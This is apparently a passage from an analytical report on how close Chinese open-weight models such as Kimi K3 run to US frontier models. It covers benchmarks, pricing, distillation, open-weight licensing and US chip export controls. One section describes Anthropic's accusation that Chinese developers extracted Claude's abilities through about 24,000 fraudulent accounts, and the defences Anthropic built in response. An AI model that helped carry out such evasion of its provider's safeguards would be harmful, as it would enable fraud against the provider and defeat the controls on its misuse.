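For a while the forecast seemed accurate. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Then the American companies released new models. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

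On 3 December itself, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. His Progress Index is a different scale from the Intelligence Index, so this does not strictly test the forecast. But open models had not caught up on the Intelligence Index either. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This 18-point gap cannot be compared directly with August's three-point gap, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks. The forecast of zero was wrong on both scales, and Dborin's flat average was much closer to Raschka's result.

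Longer forecasts also depend on which index is used. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on ECI.

### Turnover among the leading companies

Like open-weight developers, a closed rival with an equally good model can resist a leader, and the lead has changed hands often. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The next-longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for its o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

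A company can lead for much longer than any of its models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so the company led for 194 days in a row. That streak is better evidence on whether one company could get far ahead of the others than the seven-week median for individual models.

Frequent releases also shorten each model's time in the lead, even when no rival is gaining. In the era of agents, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a leading model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A company that releases four small improvements in a year will have four short leads instead of one long one.

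Some of the changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any increase in the central score. In its June figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, a difference far inside the margin of error. Near-ties like this suggest that two companies were about equally capable, which matters more for the balance between them than which was nominally ahead.

All of these leaders were American, so the rivalry between them was no check on the United States itself.

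### Prices and use

Commoditisation requires many suppliers and falling prices as well as a close follower. As a rough comparison, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on the Intelligence Index in August and Kimi K3 cost $0.84, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored only three points more.

Smaller models can also now do work that once needed large ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. A model with fewer parameters generally needs less computation for each answer. OpenAI also lowered the cost of GPT-4's level of capability by building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much smarter. However, The Decoder found that the most capable American models kept getting more expensive.

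Prices are an imperfect guide to power because customers pay the listed price for Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic pays only what it costs to run. A company that used its own model to build up force would therefore have a smaller cost disadvantage than list prices imply, or none.

Customers use open-weight models heavily. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and by August 2026 Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March, although the comparison favours Fireworks because its figure is from five months later.

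Spending still favours the leading models, partly because they cost more per task. If GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5 each did half of all tasks at the August prices, GLM-5.3 would earn less than a quarter of the money. Many customers also choose to pay extra for the best model. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the firm's own tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he kept expecting to want cheaper and faster models, but that being smarter still seemed to matter most.

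Low prices can hurt followers as well as leaders. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, China has more than 1,100 language models and a price war, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the country's AI industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. If low prices drive developers out of business, fewer will be left to keep up with the leaders.

### What the scores leave out

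Every lag above starts from a public release, and a developer may have had the model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. It then led for 352 days, so about 19 months passed between the end of its training and the release of the first public model to beat it. Rivals also had unreleased models, so their true lag was probably shorter, but nobody outside the companies could measure it. Developers have since held back some models because of what they can do, so public releases are now a poorer guide to how capable the best models are.

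Benchmarks may favour followers. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies, open and closed, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. The resulting scores are genuine but can exaggerate how well a model handles other tasks. GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals for this reason.

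A benchmark can also understate a lead when both models already answer most of its questions correctly, because few questions are left on which the better model can score higher. In September 2026, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, which Mint reported as China being only 3 per cent behind.

Few of these tests measure the abilities that matter most for coercive power. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none covered cyberattack, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that was not on Moonshot's list, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

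Performance on long tasks is the hardest to judge. Breaking into a well-defended network or planning a seizure of power would take weeks or months of connected work, in which one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Two models that do equally well on hour-long tasks might perform very differently on a month-long one. Coding tests such as SWE-Marathon, which is on Moonshot's list, now cover longer pieces of work, but a model that is weak on long tasks can still score well on an overall index if it does well on short ones.

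## Kimi K3: how a follower catches up and why it publishes its model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, began selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the model's weights later that month. K3 came within a few months of the best closed models on most measures. A follower can catch up like this partly by ordinary means, such as reading other companies' papers and hiring their staff. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, for training. Publishing the weights was a separate choice. If Moonshot had kept them private, K3 would have been one more closed rival to the American models, and only Moonshot would have controlled it.

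### Two models from the same base

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for its predecessor, which Moonshot AI described in *Kimi K2* (2025). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to the company's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). It can therefore store a great deal while doing only modest computation per token.

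Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the difference. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat both rivals on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, with 42 against 35 and 39. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 43.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3.

Three months later the company launched K3.1 Pro without training a new base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favour the behaviour that scored well. Customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, and Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

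On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, Moonshot reported 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprinted the full table, in which K3.1 Pro compares less well. On a scientific version of the same benchmark, it scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1.

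K3.1 Pro also ranked lower in ordinary use than the headline result suggests. Agent Arena ranks models on real working sessions, using signals such as whether users complain or confirm that a task is finished. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. It still scored 5.1 per cent better than the average model, compared with 0.9 per cent for K3. A follower can evidently improve considerably in three months by post-training alone.

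### Papers, staff and theft

Moonshot publishes many of its methods, and other developers use them. K3 relies on one called Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model keeps a record of every earlier token, so the memory grows with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead. For each new token, the model looks up what the summary already contains related to that token and writes in only the difference, while obsolete information fades.

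*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests of the method on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. It raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points compared with an earlier method of the same type, and the developers adopted it for three of every four layers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in the South Korean government's programme for "sovereign" AI. The model's developers drew on Moonshot's 2025 findings in deciding how many attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, to give it. Moonshot also published parts of its software infrastructure with K3, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

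The closed leaders disclose less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method when it released the model in 2023. But rivals can see from a product what is possible and look for a way to do it. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, every major developer was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Much of the idea was therefore public before the first product appeared. Once it did, rivals were in a similar position to Soviet physicists after Hiroshima, who knew that a bomb could work and had some published information to start from.

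People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in 2023. By that December, Mistral had released Mixtral-8x7B, which Cloutier and colleagues credit with moving open models towards GPT-4's level. However, new staff cannot bring their old employer's chips or customers. Moves between American companies also do little to help a Chinese follower directly, though they make it harder for any one American company to stay ahead.

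A follower that stole a model's weights would have the same model at once. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Thieves can also take designs and plans. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

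Stealing a model would let a follower catch up only temporarily. The thief would not have the team that built the model, and would fall behind again as the victim released better ones. But a group that needed only a few months to turn AI into coercive power might not care about falling behind later. Theft is also the only way discussed here to get a model that its developer has never let outsiders use.

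### How distillation works

Distillation passes skills from a stronger model, the teacher, to a weaker one, the student. A developer writes many tasks of the kind it wants the student to learn, such as fixing software bugs, and collects the teacher's answers. It then checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and trains the student on those that pass.

Suppose the task is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Training changes the student's weights *θ* so as to reduce

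$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The total is small if the student would probably have written the same answer itself. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at similar tasks it has not seen.

The teacher can also set tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns from its own successes as well as the teacher's answers, so it may end up better than the teacher at some things.

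The student mostly learns methods, such as how to divide a problem into steps or when to use a search tool. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects the tasks leave out. It must also already be fairly capable, or it will copy the form of the answers without being able to solve new problems. Distillation therefore saves a follower much of the work of post-training but not the cost of a large base model.

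AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of taking Claude's abilities on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

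| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. In Moonshot's case, it said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

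DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges, so distilling Claude is unlikely to have contributed much to its models. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are also few compared with the data used in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Even if each exchange yielded 10,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the total would be 34 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, more than 450 times as many.

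The exchanges could still have mattered despite that comparison, because post-training uses far less text than pre-training, and a good worked example of a difficult task is much more useful than an ordinary web page. K3 also later did best at the abilities that Anthropic says Moonshot sought, especially coding and agent work. But every developer was working on those abilities in 2026, because customers paid for them, so the match is weak evidence that distillation was the cause.

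Anthropic claims that the progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. It published no test of how good their models would have been without the exchanges, and outsiders can't easily run one. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its platform, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the model's pre-training data. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because it competes with all three companies and supports American export controls on chips. It used the accusation to argue that Chinese progress does not show those controls have failed. These points don't make its count of the exchanges wrong, but they are reasons to be careful with the claim about dependence.

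Distillation can start very soon after a release. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to that model within 24 hours. The follower still has to collect answers, train its own model and test it, which takes weeks or months. It also can't begin until the leader lets customers use the model, so followers couldn't distil a system that a company used only internally.

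In its February post, Anthropic said it had built systems to detect patterns of use typical of distillation, was sharing technical information with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and had tightened identity checks on some types of account. It was also developing changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for customers.

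Such defences can hurt the leader, because stricter checks can turn away honest customers. Their effect on the follower is hard to measure. The late-2026 delays at Z.ai and Moonshot may mean that distillation had mattered a great deal, but both companies were also short of chips. If later Chinese models fell behind mainly in coding and agent work while keeping pace elsewhere, reduced distillation would be a more likely explanation than the chip shortage.

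### Falling training costs

A follower also benefits because the same level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed, and better chips lower its price.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year. Other estimates put the yearly fall at about sixfold, or at between 16-fold and 60-fold. If the yearly factor is *g*, a hundredfold fall takes

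$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years, and a tenfold fall takes half as long.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The estimates may differ partly because they include different things. One that includes gains from copying a leader's outputs will be higher than one that covers only better algorithms. Anyone who adds an allowance for distillation to the 60-fold figure may therefore be counting distillation twice.

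Moonshot's own figure is near the bottom of the range. The company says that changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into progress. The two models came out about a year apart, and at that rate the compute needed for a given capability would take five years to fall a hundredfold. The figure is weak evidence about the long-run rate, because it comes from the company and covers only one step between two models. But it does suggest that Moonshot could not have stayed within a few months of the leaders through efficiency alone if its budget had been much smaller than theirs. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by seven months even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, and by more than two years if it fell threefold.

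A fall in costs helps the leader too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of lower costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model on the same budget.

If a leader has $1 billion for training and a follower has $10 million, a hundredfold fall in training costs lets the follower afford the model that the leader had at the start. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys as much progress as $100 billion would have bought at the start. If costs fall threefold each year and neither budget changes, the follower's models get much better but stay 4.2 years behind the leader's.

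Which effect matters more depends on how good a country's AI must be to resist an attack. If the country can protect its networks once its AI reaches some fixed level, the access effect will eventually make it safe. If it needs AI about as good as the attacker's, the performance effect may leave it exposed for as long as the attacker has the larger budget.

The A.X K2 project illustrates the access effect. Its developers planned to train a 688-billion-parameter model in a main run of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or roughly 860,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, that run would cost $3.4 million. Staff, data, failed experiments and post-training would add a great deal, but a medium-sized company could still afford it. However, a large model isn't necessarily a good one, so this is not the cost of catching up with the frontier.

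Moonshot used its efficiency gain to train a model with nearly three times as many parameters as K2, rather than a cheaper version of K2. Followers as well as leaders tend to use such gains to build more capable models, which is why the number of developers near the frontier can stay small even as the cost of training a model of a given capability falls.

Running costs are falling too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that, despite the name, is unrelated to Moonshot's. It reports that one with 36 billion parameters matched or beat some models that use eight times as many parameters for each token. The closed model GPT-5.6 Luna still did better with long documents and factual questions. Small models like these are cheap enough for many groups to run in large numbers, but their weaker performance on long documents could matter in any operation that lasts for weeks.

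Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before those capabilities become widely available. The leader can use the same period to turn its capabilities into force. Governments can use the time only if the leader tells them what it has found or they find out for themselves.

### Why companies give their models away

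Training a model like K3 is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets other people run the model without paying it. This makes sense for some companies because they earn their money elsewhere. Meta, which published the Llama models, earns most of its money from advertising and did not want to depend on a rival's AI. Good free models also make it harder for competitors to charge high prices for their own. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models, whoever made them. It publishes open models called Nemotron and also hosts K3. Amazon publishes open weights too, and rents out computers on which customers can run them.

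Moonshot has no such business. It sells access to its own models, so every company that hosts K3 is a possible competitor. Its reasons for publishing K3 probably have more to do with being a follower. Customers who want the best closed model can buy Claude or GPT, and a closed K3 would usually have been their third choice. An open K3 lets a bank or a ministry run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own work and keep its data away from any foreign supplier, which the leaders do not offer.

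Publication also brings Moonshot free help. Other developers test its methods at their own expense, as the AliceAI team did. Moonshot contributed code for K3 to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. This contribution makes it easier for customers to adopt the model and for others to improve the software.

Moonshot AI's licence for the K3 weights lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, but sets conditions for large businesses. A business that offers the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. A product that earns more than $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3". Small hosts can compete freely, but Moonshot can set terms for large ones, which limits how far the price can fall towards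 the cost of running the model.

The licence exempts internal use, so a company, police force or army could run K3 for its own purposes without owing Moonshot anything or asking its permission, as long as it obeys the law. The main obstacle is hardware. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and Moonshot recommends running the model on a linked group of at least 64 AI chips. Many governments and large companies can manage this, but very few individuals can.

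Moonshot also had official encouragement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted K3 as a local achievement. Open models can give a country influence abroad because foreign companies build products on them and foreign engineers learn to use them. They can also reduce a country's dependence on other countries, which is the aim of South Korea's sovereign AI programme.

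Grogan (2026) takes this argument further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He argues that open weights suit governments better than closed models because a government with its own copy does not depend on a supplier's policies or finances. He points to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, which it designated a supply chain risk in February 2026. His point about copies is sound, but a government still needs chips to run the model, and its copy will not improve unless it can develop the model further or somebody publishes a better one.

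American companies disagree about whether open weights serve their country's interests. Anthropic refused to sign the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In a February post, it had warned that if developers publish distilled models, dangerous capabilities can spread beyond any government's control, and that authoritarian governments could use such models for cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

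Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count the spread of power among the benefits of open weights. They argue that open weights let more countries and companies develop and govern AI, and let defenders inspect the models and run them on their own systems. Several of them work for Z.ai, which publishes its own models, so they have an interest in the question, as Anthropic does. They also accept much of the case against openness, including that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that its developer can no longer see how anyone uses it.

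Both sides could be right about different groups. An open model strengthens a small country with no AI developer of its own, and it helps a repressive government in the same way. It does less for somebody with a laptop, because frontier models need so much hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Those groups are also the most able to use the models to resist a would-be monopolist.

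### What could end the releases

The need for revenue is already changing Moonshot's behaviour. K2's licence required only that very successful products display the model's name. K3's licence also requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, was not priced as a cheap substitute. K3.1 Pro then cost a third less than K3, so the company cannot charge whatever it likes.

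According to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. New shareholders may ask why it gives its main product to competitors. Moonshot could respond without closing its models completely, either by publishing only smaller models or by waiting longer to release the weights. It released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after customers could first use the model, and it could extend that delay to six months.

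If one company stopped publishing its models, others could continue. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) names MiniMax, Meituan and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers with very large models finished or in preparation. A developer that is behind has the most reason to publish, since it has few paying customers to lose. But if it caught up with the leaders, it would have more to gain from selling exclusive access, and the best open models might then come from a developer further behind.

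A developer could also hold back a capability because it is dangerous. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published model solved 81 per cent of the difficult security problems in the company's own test, and a version without the restrictions solved 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, an outside test of exploiting software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 and GPT-6 Astra 100.

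Moonshot therefore published the rest of the model while withholding part of one ability. Developers may be more willing to do this than to keep a whole model closed, because they give up less. A country relying on open models could then be close to the frontier in office work and coding but further behind in hacking and network defence. However, one company's restraint does not stop others from offering the same ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same internal test, more than the model Moonshot had restricted.

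Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set lower limits on dangerous capabilities than closed developers do because, unlike closed developers, they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. If developers follow this advice, the lag will be longer for the most dangerous abilities than on general benchmarks. How much longer would depend on how soon defenders were ready, and there is no agreed test of their readiness.

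The Chinese government could end publication faster than financial pressure or caution would. If it decided that its companies' best models were too valuable to share, it could forbid their publication and keep them for its own use. The United States would still have a Chinese rival with comparable AI, but countries that had relied on Chinese weights would have to buy access, build their own models or make do with the last ones published. An American ban on Chinese open models would restrict users and hosts in the United States but would not remove the files from anywhere else.

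K3.1 Pro will remain available even if Moonshot never publishes another model, but its capabilities would stay fixed. They might still be enough for years to find flaws in old software, but they would help less and less against a leader whose models kept improving.

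## Chip controls: the resource that does not spread with the model

Anyone can copy the weights of Kimi K3, but not the chips needed to run it. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad.

### Identical models, twenty times the chips

Suppose two governments both run K3, which needs a linked group of 64 chips. The smaller government has 6,400 chips, enough for 100 groups, and the larger has 128,000, enough for 2,000. Both want to search 10,000 common programs for security flaws, and each group takes one day to search one program. The larger government finishes in five days and the smaller in 100. The smaller government lags by 95 days on this job, even though it runs the same model.

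The larger government could instead use the 100 days to search every program 20 times. If each search has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 finds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The larger government then has a 61 per cent chance of finding the flaw when the smaller one has missed it. The chance of the reverse is 2 per cent. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because a model tends to overlook the same things each time.

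Extra chips help most with work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching programs for flaws or reading a population's messages. They help less when each step depends on the one before, and they cannot make a factory or a human accomplice work faster. A leader with plenty of compute could therefore shorten the conversion time for a cyberattack much more than for a drone army.

Sharing the strongest models, as Forethought recommends, may therefore not be enough. Forethought also wants rules against misuse where everyone can use the same model but a few people control most of the compute needed to get the best results from it.

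### How many copies one project could run

Forethought's estimate that an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 depends on how much computation a human brain does, which nobody knows. Its authors use a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Their results imply that one project would have about 10²³ operations per second available, so

$$\text{number of copies} = \frac{10^{23}}{\text{operations per second for each copy}}.$$

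This gives a million copies using the high estimate for the brain and ten billion using the low one. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so Forethought multiplies by roughly five and gets the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers.

If expert-level AI needed a hundred times as much computation as a brain, every figure would be a hundred times smaller. The company would also have to use its chips for this work instead of using them to serve customers or train new models. It could run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do 30 working days of thinking in one day.

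With a range this wide, we can't estimate well how powerful any one company would be. The uncertainty matters much less for the balance between rivals, because a rival with a twentieth of the chips can run a twentieth of the copies, whatever the right figure for the brain is.

### Who controls the chips

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI compute, but they do not build all the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so their suppliers have power over them. All five companies are American, so one government has legal authority over them.

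The industry that makes the chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and almost all of that memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

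A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips. A country that wants its own supply must master all of them, and a single advanced factory takes years to build. Shares of the world's compute therefore change much more slowly than the ranking of the best models.

### How Chinese companies came to rent American chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. A year later it strengthened the controls, according to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set limits for individual countries. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule,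 according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the processing speed of the older H100 but more memory. BIS began considering licence applications case by case in January 2026. But an American licence did not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government could also discourage purchases. In 2025 it had warned companies against buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

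Companies based in China could not lawfully buy advanced AI chips, but they could apparently pay to use them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The investment bank Natixis, in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, cites an estimate that overseas rental provides 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could provide 32 per cent in 2027. South-east Asia hosts about two-thirds of this rented computing power.

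This helps explain why Chinese models stayed within months of American ones during four years of chip controls. Their developers were still using American chips, so their progress is not evidence that a country can keep up without them.

### The November 2026 rule

A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, drew attention to these rentals. American officials were investigating the company, and reports linked its owner to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its export restriction list, according to Ko's *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia’s data centers*.

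By then BIS had issued a new rule, in force from 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to provide a data centre with advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will give a company based in China, or owned by a Chinese parent, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has, if the owner later starts using them for such a customer. Operators that were already providing this access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

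The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 16,000, so the limit is equal to 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The 512 B200s planned for South Korea's A.X K2 exceed it, so a Chinese company would need a licence to rent the same cluster.

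The limit affects training models more than running them. A Chinese company could still rent enough B200s for five 64-chip groups running K3 without reaching it. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres only if they share computing resources or workloads, so a company might be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would not help much with training one large model, but copies of a finished model can run at separate sites.

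Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also now need licences, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate exception. The rule restricts which companies' chip designs a manufacturer can make and ship without a licence. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. American policy now relies more heavily on chip controls to keep the country's lead.

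The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently assuming that it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. A data centre owner that loses its main customer has good reason to challenge this in court.

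Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that data-centre operators in Asia were already trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule may not explain the whole fall, because the price had begun falling in October. The price was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, so computing power had not become plentiful.

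If Chinese companies lost all their overseas capacity and could not replace it, they would keep 77 per cent of their computing power. The American advantage would grow by about 30 per cent, and by more if American companies rented the chips the Chinese companies had given up.

### Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

The rule is too recent to explain most of the delays in Chinese AI. One delayed model is Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, a person familiar with the project said that American defences against distillation had caused part of the delay so far, and that the chip rule could postpone the release further. Tom's Hardware cited Reuters but blamed the delay on reduced access to chips. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

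Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent from overseas suppliers. Reuters' source said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses this access completely, and that capacity within China could not replace it. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe, but this may not help for long because the rule applies there too. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

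A six-month delay would give a leader that much longer to turn its AI into coercive power. But these forecasts come from unnamed people and are about a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

DeepSeek is trying to depend less on Nvidia by moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to CANN, the equivalent for Huawei's Ascend chips. It had earlier failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025). Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek then trained the model on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for running it, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

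Huawei's chips are still much slower. Tom's Hardware compares its forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion | 18 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
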